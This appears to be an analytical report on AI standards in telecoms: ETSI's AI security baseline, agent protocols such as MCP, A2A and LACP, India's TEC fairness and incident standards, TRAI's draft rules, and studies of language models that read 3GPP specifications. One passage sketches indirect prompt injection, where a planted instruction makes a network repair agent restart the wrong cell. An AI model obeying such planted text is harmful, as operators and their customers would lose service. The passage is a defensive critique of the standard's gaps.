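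ETSI has done this before with connected consumer devices, such as cameras and baby monitors, writing a short security baseline and then a companion specification for testing products against it. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* quotes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as saying the companion makes test results comparable. Like EN 304 223, the baseline began as a British code of practice, and since 2024 British law has made three of its requirements compulsory, including a ban on default passwords that are the same on every device. EN 304 223 could take the same route, but it is much easier to check whether devices share a password than whether a company manages security risks.

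AI models also change after an assessment. In January 2026 ETSI published TS 104 008, a framework for continuous auditing meant to support compliance with the AI Act, according to CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment*. The framework suits systems such as a fault-prediction model that the operator retrains every month.

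### What the standard leaves out

ETSI says its standards must be unambiguous, precise and testable, but many provisions of its AI security standard fall short of that. One requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify which attacks, how strong they may be or what failure rate is acceptable. System operators can also weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk, so two operators with the same vulnerability can make opposite choices and both conform to the standard.

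Some of this vagueness is justified, because the same text covers both a ten-megabyte fault predictor and a large language model, and a numerical limit that suited one would not suit the other. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that ETSI meant the first version as an "international benchmark", which also favours breadth. Detail can go into the test specification or documents for particular industries. ETSI's work programme has included one such document for telecoms, TR 104 051, on the security and privacy problems of AI.

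The thin treatment of AI agents is harder to excuse. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or a trouble ticket, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it by name. The most useful provision for agents, 5.1.2-6, requires developers and system operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Under that rule, a repair agent could restart a cell but not change billing records. The rule wouldn't stop a planted instruction from making the agent restart the wrong cell.

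### The letter signed in Seoul

ETSI, Korea's TTA and Japan's TTC have signed a letter of intent in Seoul to study an international alliance for AI standards, according to TeleSemana's *ETSI, TTA y TTC firman una carta de intención* (2026), which reported on the bodies' communiqué on 2 November 2026. The study could lead to an industry-led AI Partnership Project (AIPP) that would take 3GPP as its reference. The project would coordinate standards on security, interoperability and a human-centred approach to AI.

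The letter allows "preliminary activities", according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. It does not create the AIPP, set a deadline for a decision, or specify which technologies or test methods the project would cover. Bettina Funk, who chairs ETSI's general assembly, said that regions do not always share the same priorities for AI standards and that the cooperation could focus on standards for specific needs.

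The three bodies already work together. All are partners in 3GPP, ETSI and TTA renewed their cooperation agreement in March 2025, and ETSI's director general dates its partnership with TTC to November 1999 (Ellsberger, in *European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI)*). They also have reason to want a similar partnership for AI. In a March presentation, ETSI (2026) put the annual revenue that 3GPP standards make possible at €1.1 trillion.

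### What made 3GPP work

3GPP's rival, 3GPP2, wrote a competing 3G standard, and operators converged on 3GPP's specifications only with 4G. Founding the partnership was therefore not enough to produce a single worldwide standard, which took about ten years of operators' choices. The AIPP would enter a more crowded field, which already includes the international AI standards of ISO and IEC, the European committee working on the AI Act, and ITU.

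3GPP's seven regional partners include organisations from all the largest markets for network equipment, and three of them have signed the AI letter. ATIS of the United States and CCSA of China have not, although the leading AI developers are mostly American and Chinese. Companies from both countries could still take part through ETSI, whose 900 or more members come from over 60 countries. Their engineers could then contribute, but there would be no partner to publish the results as an American or Chinese standard.

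Other groupings are also forming. *China calls for cooperation on AI with foundation of WAICO* (Barton) reports that 30 countries joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, in July. WAICO deals with governance between states and does not rule out technical cooperation, but it gives Beijing less reason to follow a body that Europe, Korea and Japan set up. In November the GSMA and ITU signed their own non-binding letter of intent on open AI for telecoms, which has no funding or timeline yet (de Looper, 2026, *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI*).

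Patent licensing helped 3GPP because it let companies earn money from research they contributed to a shared standard. AI companies mostly earn money by keeping their models secret and selling access to them, and they tend to publish the software that connects models to other programs under open-source licences. A policy of reasonable royalties would offer these companies little, and it could deter open-source developers, who cannot collect royalties from people who copy their code.

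The most important condition was that buyers needed equipment from different makers to work together. A company that rents a chatbot usually gets the model, servers and interface from one supplier, and the chatbot doesn't have to exchange anything with a competitor's. A shared security standard would still help buyers compare suppliers, but a chatbot would still work if its supplier ignored the standard. Of the three aims in the Seoul letter, only interoperability creates the kind of pressure that makes 3GPP's specifications hard to ignore. The other two would need contracts, certification or law to create similar pressure.

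AI agents have to work with other companies' products. An agent that repairs a network has to read one supplier's database, run another's tools and perhaps negotiate with a third supplier's agent. Companies have already written protocols for this without a standards body.

### Protocols that spread by use

The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside data and tools, in November 2024. A tool provider sets up a server, which sends the application a list of its tools, much like the tool repositories in the proposals for the 6G core. The language model chooses a tool, the application sends the call, and the server returns the result. If the vendor in the earlier example put its fault predictor behind an MCP server, any assistant that supports MCP could use it to find which cells were at risk.

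Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let AI agents communicate with each other. Each agent has a published "card" that describes what it can do. The operator's repair agent could use the card to find the equipment maker's agent, request a replacement for a failing amplifier and track the order.

Both protocols spread without a vote. Their developers published the specifications and working code, other companies adopted them, and each new tool gave the next developer a reason to use the same protocol. Formal structures came later, and MCP is now part of the work of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, whose participants include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. According to *韓, 에이전틱 AI 글로벌 표준 경쟁 합류…ETRI, AAIF 가입* (박, 2026), Korea's state research institute ETRI joined the foundation in August 2026 to help shape MCP and other core specifications. Korea is therefore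 pursuing both routes, with ETRI in the foundation and TTA in the talks with ETSI.

This route is fast. MCP's maintainers published three revisions in its first year, while 3GPP takes well over a year to finish one Release. But security can lag. The first version of MCP had no standard way to authorise access to a remote server, and the developers added one four months later. Operators that plan to keep equipment for ten years must also cope with a protocol that changes every few months, and they had no say in its original design.

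### Should agents have a telecom-style protocol?

Li, Liu and Yuen argue in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (2025) that existing protocols for communication between LLM agents are not good enough for 6G networks and other systems where mistakes are dangerous. They compare seven protocols released between 2023 and 2025 and find gaps in security and in how they handle multi-step tasks. Their proposed protocol, LACP, borrows three ideas from telecoms: open standards agreed by consensus, security built in from the start, and separate layers that engineers can change independently.

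LACP's top layer has three basic message types: PLAN for an intention, ACT for a call to a tool and OBSERVE for the result. The middle layer signs each message, gives it a transaction number and supports two-phase commit, in which every participant confirms that it is ready before any of them acts. An agent changing the settings of two neighbouring cells could use this to ensure that either both change or neither does. The bottom layer carries the messages over ordinary internet protocols.

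The researchers built a prototype and sent 10,000 requests to it and to a server without security. LACP added about 0.03 milliseconds to each request, or roughly 3 per cent. It made a 51-byte message six times as long, but a 1,964-byte message only 30 per cent longer. The prototype also rejected a payment that an attacker had changed from 100 to 10,000 after signing, and a valid message that someone sent twice. These results show that signing messages adds little delay. They are weaker evidence for a new standard, because everything ran on one local machine, the comparison was with an unprotected server, and no experiment tested two-phase commit.

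Li, Liu and Yuen answer four objections:

- Standards stifle innovation. They reply that LACP fixes only how agents communicate and leaves their intelligence to developers.
- Agents' tasks are too varied for one language. LACP standardises a few message types and leaves the content open.
- The extra data will slow agents down. Compact encodings can reduce it, and the cost is small next to the gain in reliability.
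- Existing protocols are sufficient. None of them, in the researchers' comparison, combines full security with guarantees for transactions.

The first and third replies are convincing. The second doesn't solve the problem, because two agents can agree that a message is an ACT and still disagree about whether "restart the cell" includes reversing last night's update. 3GPP's specifications are useful largely because they settle such details. The fourth reply has weakened since 2025, as the existing protocols have kept changing. In the researchers' own comparison, A2A already supported signed messages, so adding transactions to it looks easier than persuading its users to switch.

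Their main historical example also supports the opposite conclusion. They compare today's agents with the "protocol wars" between incompatible computer networks, which ended when everyone adopted TCP/IP, the internet's protocols. Its rival was OSI, a layered design from ISO and ITU's standardisation arm. TCP/IP had spread through use before that formal alternative was ready.

### ETSI's new committee for networks, cloud and AI

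ETSI's most concrete work on agents is in TC NET, a new committee it announced in June (ETSI, 2026). The committee covers the combination of networks, cloud computing and AI, including interactions between AI systems and networks that agents operate. ETSI describes this work as complementary to 3GPP's, but the two may be hard to keep separate because 3GPP is deciding how agents should work in the 6G core.

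TC NET first met from 7 to 9 October 2026 and elected Ricard Vilalta of the Catalan research centre CTTC as chair, with vice-chairs from Telefónica, China Telecom, DOCOMO and Apple, according to TeleSemana's *ETSI inicia el desarrollo de estándares para integrar redes, nube, edge* (2026). One of its four working groups covers agentic and autonomous networks, and another covers harmonisation and validation. The committee will take over work from four older ETSI groups, including the one on automated management, but has no timetable for doing so. It has not published a specification. Its second meeting opens on 9 December.

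TC NET would do better to build on MCP and A2A than to write a rival protocol. ETSI already has a procedure for adopting outside specifications, which it has used for those of the O-RAN Alliance. It could take a stable version of a protocol and add what operators lack: precise definitions of network operations, rules on permissions, and tests that an agent from any supplier has to pass. The AIPP could then start with those tests, which buyers in South Korea, Japan and France could all put in their contracts even if the US and China never joined.

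## India's AI tests for telecom networks

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, has written voluntary AI standards. It also writes standards for telecom equipment and networks, sets the requirements for testing products against them, and represents India at the ITU (Department of Telecommunications, 2026). The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), a separate body that regulates operators and advises the government, has drafted duties for every operator that uses AI.

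| Document | Author | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for Fairness Assessment and Rating of AI Systems (draft number TEC 57050:2022) | TEC | Draft in December 2022, final version in 2023 |
| Standard for assessing and rating the robustness of AI systems | TEC | Proposed in 2024, still in development in September 2025 |
| Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database (TEC 57090:2025) | TEC | Released in December 2025, listed in the official gazette in April 2026 |
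| Guidelines on Responsible Use of AI in telecom networks and services | TRAI | Draft of 30 October 2026 |

### The fairness test

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025), two of whose three authors work at TEC, describes a three-step procedure. First, a detailed questionnaire about the data, the model and the conditions of use is used to rate the system's risk of bias as high, medium or low. The rating determines how much test data is needed and how varied it must be. Next, the tester chooses fairness measures that suit the use and sets a threshold for each. Finally, the tester runs the system in various scenarios and compares the results across groups.

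The standard combines the measures into two figures. The Bias Index covers one protected attribute, such as gender, and the Fairness Score covers the whole system. Both come from an earlier proposal, *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022), which gives the formulas.

Suppose a broadband operator uses a model to decide which fault complaints get a technician the same day (all the numbers are invented). The tester takes 1,000 urban and 1,000 rural complaints and knows from repair records that 400 in each group needed a visit. The model sent a technician to 360 of those 400 urban customers but to only 300 of the 400 rural ones. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the two rates:

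EOD = 360/400 − 300/400 = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15

A perfectly fair model would have a difference of 0. The model also sent unnecessary technicians to 60 of the other 600 urban customers and 30 of the other 600 rural ones, a gap of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps, 0.10. The Bias Index for location combines all three:

BI = √[Σⱼ (Mⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n] = √[(0.15² + 0.05² + 0.10²) / 3] = 0.108

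Here Mⱼ is the measured value, M′ⱼ is the ideal value (0 for differences) and n is the number of measures. The 2022 proposal allows an index of up to 0.1, so the model narrowly fails on location.

The Fairness Score is 1 − √[Σᵢ BIᵢ² / m], where BIᵢ is the index for attribute i and m is the number of protected attributes. If the index is 0.108 for location and 0.02 for gender, the score is 1 − √[(0.108² + 0.02²) / 2] = 0.92. The proposal counts 0.9 or above as fair, so the operator could advertise a fair system even though it failed on location. The model would also pass on location if the tester left out the equal opportunity difference, because the index would fall to 0.079.

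The 2022 experiments include an example of this problem. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on a German dataset of loan applicants, and it scored 0.896. After they balanced the training data between men and women, the score rose to 0.914, just above the threshold. But the score combines two measures of the training data with three measures of the model's decisions. Balancing made the two data measures perfect, while two of the three gaps in the decisions grew. An index of only the three decision measures, where a higher value means more bias, would have risen from 0.104 to 0.112.

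Under the proposal, an outside agency could also issue a certificate after checking the training data and then the model's decisions. If the developer refuses to share the training data, the agency tests only the decisions and notes the omission on the certificate. It should retest periodically, because a model that keeps learning can acquire new biases. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify who chooses the protected attributes, and they acknowledge that someone could manipulate the choice of groups to get a good result.

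Despite these weaknesses, TEC's method is more exact than ETSI's AI security standard, which contains no test methods. An operator that publishes every index, not just the overall score, would give customers and regulators useful information.

### Who has used it

The standard is voluntary, and no Indian operator appears to have published a score. In January 2026, more than two years after TEC finished the standard, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) wrote in *Nishpaksh* that practical tools for applying it were "largely absent". They built a web dashboard that runs the questionnaire, calculates the measures with confidence intervals and produces a report that follows TEC's certification template.

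The tool was tested on COMPAS, a set of American court records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. The results are puzzling because the model described as fair has an equal opportunity difference of 0.226, while the model meant to show racial bias has one of only 0.094, which is closer to the ideal value of zero. The tool also calculates the Bias Index differently from the 2022 proposal. It compares each model with the "fair" model instead of the ideal value, so a model can get a good index by being as unfair as the reference. This experiment does not validate the software, though it may still be useful.

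The standard also covers only part of the AI in a network, focusing on supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and on data in tables. This suits a credit check or the technician model. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending the standard to images, text and large language models, which would cover customer service chatbots. An AI agent that changes network settings would need other tests.

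Spam filters are a good candidate for the existing test. Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections* reports that Indian operators block about 400 million spam calls a day. If one in a thousand of those calls were legitimate (an invented rate), the filters would wrongly block 400,000 calls a day. A tester could check whether the mistakes mostly affect small businesses or callers from particular regions. TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, has called for review mechanisms for this kind of automated classification, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026).

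### Robustness and incident records

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its data are faulty, conditions change or someone attacks it. *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (Suraksha, 2024) reported in November 2024 that TEC proposed to develop voluntary standards for assessing and rating the robustness of AI in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) reported that the work was still under way in September 2025, along similar lines to the fairness standard. It is unclear whether TEC has issued a robustness standard since.

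If TEC follows the fairness model, a questionnaire would come first, then a choice of measures and thresholds, then tests. One plausible measure is how much of its accuracy a model keeps when its data is bad. For example, if a model finds 80 of 100 faults with complete alarm records and 60 when a tenth of the alarms are missing, it keeps 75 per cent of its performance. This measure would not be enough for a network, because it does not cover two other concerns that Lahoti listed in September 2026: whether staff can quickly override a wrong decision, and whether service continues when an AI function is unavailable. Testing these requires the operator's whole system, including its staff, which a supplier's laboratory cannot provide.

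In December 2025, TEC released a standard that gives companies a common structure for an AI incident database (Bansal, 2025, *India's Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*). Under the draft, a report would include the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of the harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The aim was to learn from incidents, not to punish the companies that report them. TEC's standard applies after something has gone wrong, whereas ITU-T's Q.4081 covers monitoring models for gradual decline.

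Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, argue that existing databases lack the detail and common structure needed for consistent analysis. A shared format would let a regulator notice, for instance, that three operators had the same fault with one vendor's model, but only if the operators filed reports and someone pooled them.

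TEC presented the incident standard as voluntary at a summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom*. On 17 April the Government of India (2026) notified it under the Telecommunications Act 2023 as one of the "standards for telecommunication equipment". Notification gives the standard official status, but the notice does not require anyone to keep a database or report to one.

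India is also promoting the format internationally. In June 2026 it submitted a revision of a draft ITU-T Recommendation on AI incident databases, *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (Department of Telecommunications, 2026). The draft covers cable broadband networks, so even if ITU-T approves it, mobile operators would need a separate text.

### What TRAI wants operators to do

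On 20 July 2023 TRAI (2023) published recommendations on AI and big data in telecoms. Its most ambitious proposal was an independent Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, as TelecomTalk's *TRAI Releases Recommendations on AI and Big Data in Telecom Sector* reported. TRAI also favoured self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. The recommendations do not bind the government, and its formal response to the proposed authority is unclear.

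The government has since issued the India AI Governance Guidelines, which IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) dates to February 2026. They give companies and regulators general, practical guidance based on seven principles, including trust, fairness and accountability. TRAI drafted its October guidelines to apply those principles to telecoms and took comments until 27 November.

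The draft would make operators directly answerable for failures of the AI they use, including AI they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). Each operator would have to adopt a board-approved AI policy, classify its AI systems by risk, and report serious incidents to TRAI. TRAI has not set the reporting deadlines (Free Press Journal, *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*). Operators would also need an internal AI governance committee (Kumar, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, 2026).

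The most useful part of the draft makes operators responsible for their vendors' AI, which gives them a reason to ask for test results before buying it. TRAI could strengthen this by accepting TEC's fairness report as evidence and TEC's format for incident reports. The Indian technology industry association nasscom (2023) had already urged TEC to try out the fairness standard with TRAI in the telecom sector.

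### Should India write its own tests?

The best argument for a national test is that sources of bias differ between countries. Prakash and colleagues point out that caste, region and economic background can act as hidden sources of bias in Indian data, which a test designed around American racial categories would miss. But a national test has this advantage only if it uses Indian data, and the published results come from American and German records and an insurance dataset, none of them from a telecom network. Publishing a good Indian dataset could make TEC's test more relevant to India than refining its formulas would.

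National tests could also create a testing industry. The 2022 proposal is modeled on website security, where designated agencies already audit sites against accepted benchmarks. TEC argued that a certificate from a neutral government agency would especially help start-ups and small firms gain credibility, PTI reported. TEC has also signed an agreement with IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, to help develop and evaluate fair and robust AI, according to OpenGov Asia.

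TEC's neutrality is limited because it belongs to the same department as BSNL, the state-owned operator, whose systems it might have to assess. The pool of experts is also small. Avinash Agarwal of TEC co-wrote the 2022 proposal, received comments on the draft standard and is one of the three authors of the *Nishpaksh* tool. The standard's scores would be easier to trust if people who had no part in it did the evaluation.

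The main opposition came from BSA's *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), on behalf of software companies including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. BSA supported the aim of reducing bias but found the scoring too prescriptive, and asked TEC to limit it to high-risk uses. It preferred self-assessment because AI auditors had no agreed criteria, training or professional body, so the quality of audits would probably depend on their price. It also warned that compulsory assessment before sale could keep products out of the market, and that standards that differed from international ones could deter AI development in India.

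BSA's members would have to pay for audits, so their preference for self-assessment is unsurprising. The objection about auditors was still fair, and the shortage of tools in 2026 supports it. The trade argument is weak while the standard is voluntary. It would be stronger if the government required a certificate before sale, as it already does with test certificates for much telecom equipment, or if public tenders required one. Foreign suppliers would then have to pass an Indian test as well as meet other countries' rules, such as Europe's requirements for high-risk AI.

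nasscom supported standardisation but warned that fairness differs between sectors, so one set of measures might not suit them all. It suggested testing the draft on the government's own AI, including Digi Yatra, a facial recognition system for airport passengers. That would be a good way to start, because the government could publish the results without waiting for a company to volunteer.

### The American contrast

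The United States has no equivalent of TEC's fairness standard for telecoms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mostly regulates the service operators provide and leaves the choice of technology to them. Operators must report major network outages whether an engineer or a model caused them. The FCC has regulated AI more directly in phone calls. In February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using one in an automated call.

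The FCC does not appear to require operators to test the AI models that steer traffic or switch off cells, or to rate them for bias or robustness. Operators and their suppliers decide what to test and whether to publish the results. They can use the Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide for AI in any sector, which Agarwal, Kumar and Nene describe as broader and less detailed than TEC's standard. Indian operators have a similar choice today because TEC's tests are also voluntary. TRAI's draft would introduce requirements for incident reports and vendors' AI. American operators would still have to report outages, but not AI failures that left the network running.

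## What language models can do with telecom standards

Engineers also use AI on the standards themselves, which have become too long for anyone to read in full. Dong, Zhang and colleagues count 59,258 pages of 3GPP specifications in Release 8, the first for 4G, and 195,752 in Release 18 (*Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, 2025). Researchers have tested language models on answering questions about this text, finding faults in it, turning it into formal models and comparing companies' proposals. The results are good enough to help an engineer who checks each answer against the specification. There is much less evidence that a model can judge whether a proposed change is right, and very little that it can help members agree on one.

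### Answering questions

A language model that answers from memory often mixes up different Releases, as Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) note in *MM-Telco*. Most tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software splits the specifications into passages, finds those closest to the question and gives them to the model to base its answer on.

Simple retrieval works badly on 3GPP text because a single passage rarely contains the whole rule. Kumar and colleagues sort the references in a clause into four kinds: to another clause of the same document, to a clause of another document, to a whole document, and to a figure. In an invented example, a clause tells a phone to wait for "the period in table 4" unless an exception in another specification applies. A search for the waiting time would find that clause, but not the number in the table or the exception in the other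 specification. The same clause also appears in several Releases with small differences, so the search may return the wrong version.

*TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon Web Services and the French operator Bouygues Telecom designed to address these problems. The system splits each specification at its section headings instead of at a fixed length, and labels every passage with its Release, specification number and version. A language model writes a description of each diagram and table, which the software stores in the surrounding passage.

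When a question arrives, a model breaks it into at most three smaller questions and extracts any Release or specification it mentions. The software then scores each passage *c* against each smaller question *q*:

sim(q, c) = α · cos(v_q, v_c) + (1 − α) · lex(q, c)

The first term compares the meaning of the two texts, using lists of numbers that represent them. The second counts matching words, which helps with exact names such as "5GMM-REGISTERED". TelcoAI gives the two terms equal weight (α = 0.5). It takes the 40 best passages, discards those from the wrong Release or specification, and gives the model the best five that remain, with their diagrams.

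The main test had 41 questions from experts, covering 12 specifications. About a quarter needed several documents, and 15 per cent asked what had changed between versions. Recall is the share of the statements in the expert's answer that also appear in the system's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scored 0.42 with no documents. With the same model, the best earlier 3GPP search system scored 0.75 and TelcoAI 0.87. The researchers also added TelcoAI's features one at a time:

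| System | Recall |
|---|---|
| Simple retrieval | 0.63 |
| + splitting at section headings | 0.72 |
| + expanding the question | 0.74 |
| + parent sections and keyword search | 0.78 |
| + re-ranking and filtering by Release and specification | 0.82 |
| + diagrams | 0.87 |

Following the document's structure helped most. The choice of model mattered less, since three other models in the same system scored between 0.83 and 0.85.

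Recall ignores anything extra in an answer, which is a weakness that matters for standards. If a system gives all four statements in an expert's answer but adds that a phone "shall" retry after ten seconds, when the specification only recommends it, recall is still perfect. Ghosh and colleagues report hallucinations separately, at a rate of 5 per cent on questions that need several documents. Another language model did the checking, and only about six of the 41 questions tested changes between versions.

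TelcoAI's improvement over the earlier system was much smaller on an easier test of 100 multiple-choice questions about 3GPP text, where it scored 93 per cent and the earlier system 92. TelcoAI takes about 12 seconds per answer and cannot handle follow-up questions. The researchers expect it to reduce engineers' workload but did not measure that. Its answers cite specifications and sections, so engineers can check them against the standards.

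### Finding faults

An approved correction to a specification is also a record of a fault in the earlier version, with an explanation on the change request's cover sheet. Dong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, used these records to test whether models can find security weaknesses:

1. They collected 205,374 approved change requests and extracted the old text, new text and cover sheet from 189,904 of them.
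2. A language model flagged 4,869 as related to security. Of these, 529 also appeared on a list from earlier research, and the team picked 200 by hand as test cases.
3. They set three tasks. In fault finding, a model got only the old text and had to describe the weakness. In outlining a fix, it got the old text and the reason for the change. In explaining a change, it got the marked edits and had to work out which weakness they addressed.
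4. Each model tried each task ten times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared every answer with what the 3GPP member had written.

The researchers also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, first on 2,445 specifications and some general text, then on the three tasks using change requests of all kinds, and finally using security-related ones. They removed training examples that shared 20 consecutive words with a test answer.

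The table gives the number of test cases, out of 200, that a model got right.

| Model | Finding the fault, one attempt | Finding the fault, five attempts | Outlining a fix, five attempts | Explaining a change, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 18 | 174 | 60 |
| The same model after training | 27 | 58 | 187 | 148 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 29 | 188 | 123 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 79 | 127 | 179 | 170 |
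| o3-mini | 89 | 128 | 194 | 162 |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They did better than DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which found only 19 faults in five attempts.

The five-attempt columns flatter a model, because they count a case as solved if any of the five answers is right. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, the score for *k* attempts is:

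pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. A model that is right in two of its ten attempts scores 0.2 with one attempt and 1 − 56/252 = 0.78 with five. An engineer would receive five reports, most of them wrong, and have no way to tell from them which to believe.

#### How many of the suggested faults were real?

All 200 faults in the test were real, since 3GPP had already corrected them. The score does not measure how many of a model's other suggestions were real, because an answer that missed the known fault counts as wrong whether it describes another real weakness or an imaginary one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are a problem and warn that unverified proposals could overwhelm the analysts they are meant to help.

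Suppose a working group runs a model on 1,000 clauses, 20 of which contain a security fault, and collects five suggestions for each clause. At o3-mini's rate, the model would find about 13 of the 20 faults, but the group would have 5,000 suggestions to check. At three minutes each, that would take 250 hours.

In the study, eight doctoral students in network security each assessed 25 answers, taking 77 minutes on average, while GPT-4o took 36 seconds. The students needed about three minutes per answer even with the correct answer in front of them, so checking a suggestion about a live specification would take longer.

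Students checked 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 163 (81.5 per cent). After reading GPT-4o's explanations, they changed their minds in 29 cases, always to GPT-4o's side. Dong and colleagues treat this as calibration, but some students may have deferred to a confident explanation. The students judged only whether an answer matched the cover sheet. The researchers did not ask 3GPP delegates whether they would have supported the proposed changes.

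The team also gave its trained model the relevant passages for 30 known attacks on mobile networks. In ten attempts at each attack, the model found a weakness behind all 30, compared with 19 for an earlier tool based on formal analysis. The researchers had already picked out the right clauses, which makes the result less impressive. Finding those clauses among 195,752 pages is a large part of the work, and some faults arise only from the way several specifications interact.

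#### Drafting and explaining corrections

The high scores for outlining a fix suggest that models could draft change requests, but outlining was easier than drafting. The model already had the expert's reason for the change and only had to plan the fix, not write the new wording.

Cover sheets are terse, and training directly on them made the model worse, so a larger model expanded each one into a longer explanation. The paper's example of an expansion shows how a draft can go wrong. The cover sheet summarises the change as defining a data field inside a container for extensions. The expansion is fluent and well organised, but it seems to have the correction backwards, since it describes that placement as the fault and recommends moving the field out.

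Explaining marked changes may be a more useful task for language models than reporting faults. At the June 2026 plenary, 3GPP members had 689 change requests to approve, mostly in packs. A model could describe what each set of edits does without seeing the cover sheet, and a delegate could look closely at any request where the description and the cover sheet differ. A wrong description would waste a few minutes of the delegate's time, while a wrong fault report could start a debate in the working group.

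The trained model found 103 of the 200 faults, up from 58, when the researchers also gave it a one-sentence hint about the cause of each. The hints came from the correct answers, so the gain is an upper estimate, but it suggests that a specialist who suspects a particular clause will get more from a model than someone who gives it a whole document.

### Turning prose into state machines

A protocol is easier to test when it is written as a state machine, which lists the conditions a phone or network function can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a phone can be registered or deregistered with the core network, and a rejected request may move it from registered to deregistered. Security researchers use state machines to search for sequences of messages that leave a phone without service. 3GPP publishes its rules mostly as prose, so researchers usually build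 the state machines by hand.

*Automated Extraction of Protocol State Machines from 3GPP Specifications* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecGPT, a tool that uses five language models for this task. SpecGPT merges related sections into passages and sends each passage to every model, along with the one before it. The models list the states and transitions, and quote the condition and action for each transition word for word. SpecGPT keeps the transitions that a majority of the models found.

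Specialists spent more than 210 hours building reference models of three Release 17 protocols to score the results. NAS runs between the phone and the core network, NGAP between the base station and the core, and PFCP between two core network functions. Precision is the share of extracted transitions that are correct, recall is the share of true transitions that the tool found, and F1 combines the two.

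| Protocol | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS | 91.9% | 90.4% | 91.1% |
| PFCP | 85.7% | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| NGAP | 70.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

Voting across models improved the results considerably. On the Non-Access Stratum (NAS) protocol, the best single model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 of 85.3 per cent. The others scored lower because they produced many transitions that do not exist. All five models found all 18 NAS states, so the difficulty is in identifying the transitions between them.

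At those rates, a person still has to check the extracted transitions and look for missing ones. The NAS reference has 179 transitions. At 90.4 per cent recall, the tool would miss about 17 of them, and at 91.9 per cent precision, about 14 of those it listed would be wrong. A missing transition could cause a researcher to overlook an attack, and a false one could lead a researcher to investigate an attack that cannot happen. For NGAP, whose specification is more ambiguous, about three in ten extracted transitions are wrong.

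The matching rule may also be too generous. Zhang and colleagues count two quoted conditions as the same if they overlap by at least 75 per cent:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

A and B are the two passages, measured in words. The formula divides by the shorter one, so a fragment can match a much longer condition. Suppose the true condition is "the timer expires and the phone has no emergency call in progress", and a model quotes only "the timer expires". All three words are in the original, so the overlap is 100 per cent, even though the answer omits the part that protects an emergency call. The researchers used this formula to combine the models' answers and a similar one to score them.

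Using the tool on NAS costs about $2.70. It also found 142 transitions in the Release 15 version of NAS, about 20 per cent fewer than in Release 17. Because the protocol grew between the two Releases, the researchers consider this evidence that the tool works on other versions. But they had no reference model for Release 15, so it is unclear how many of the 142 are correct.

### Comparing companies' proposals

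Before a 3GPP meeting, the person leading a discussion has to read the members' contributions and work out where they agree. For the dispute over AI agents in the 6G core, that meant merging 48 company papers into one document.

In *Using Generative AI to Support Standardization Work* (2024), Miroslaw Staron and colleagues worked with a company that leads several 3GPP groups, using language models to identify similarities, differences and points for discussion in contributions. Correlations between the assessments of general-purpose models and those of experts and delegates ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that producing better discussion material would require models specialised in the field.

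A high correlation with the experts' ratings does not mean that a model's ratings are accurate. If a model rates every pair of papers two points closer than the experts do, the correlation is still 1, but a chair who relied on the ratings would underestimate every disagreement. Similar wording can also hide the point in dispute. Two contributions might differ only in that the network "shall" obtain the operator's approval before an agent changes a connection in one, and "should" in the other. The companies would disagree about whether approval is compulsory.

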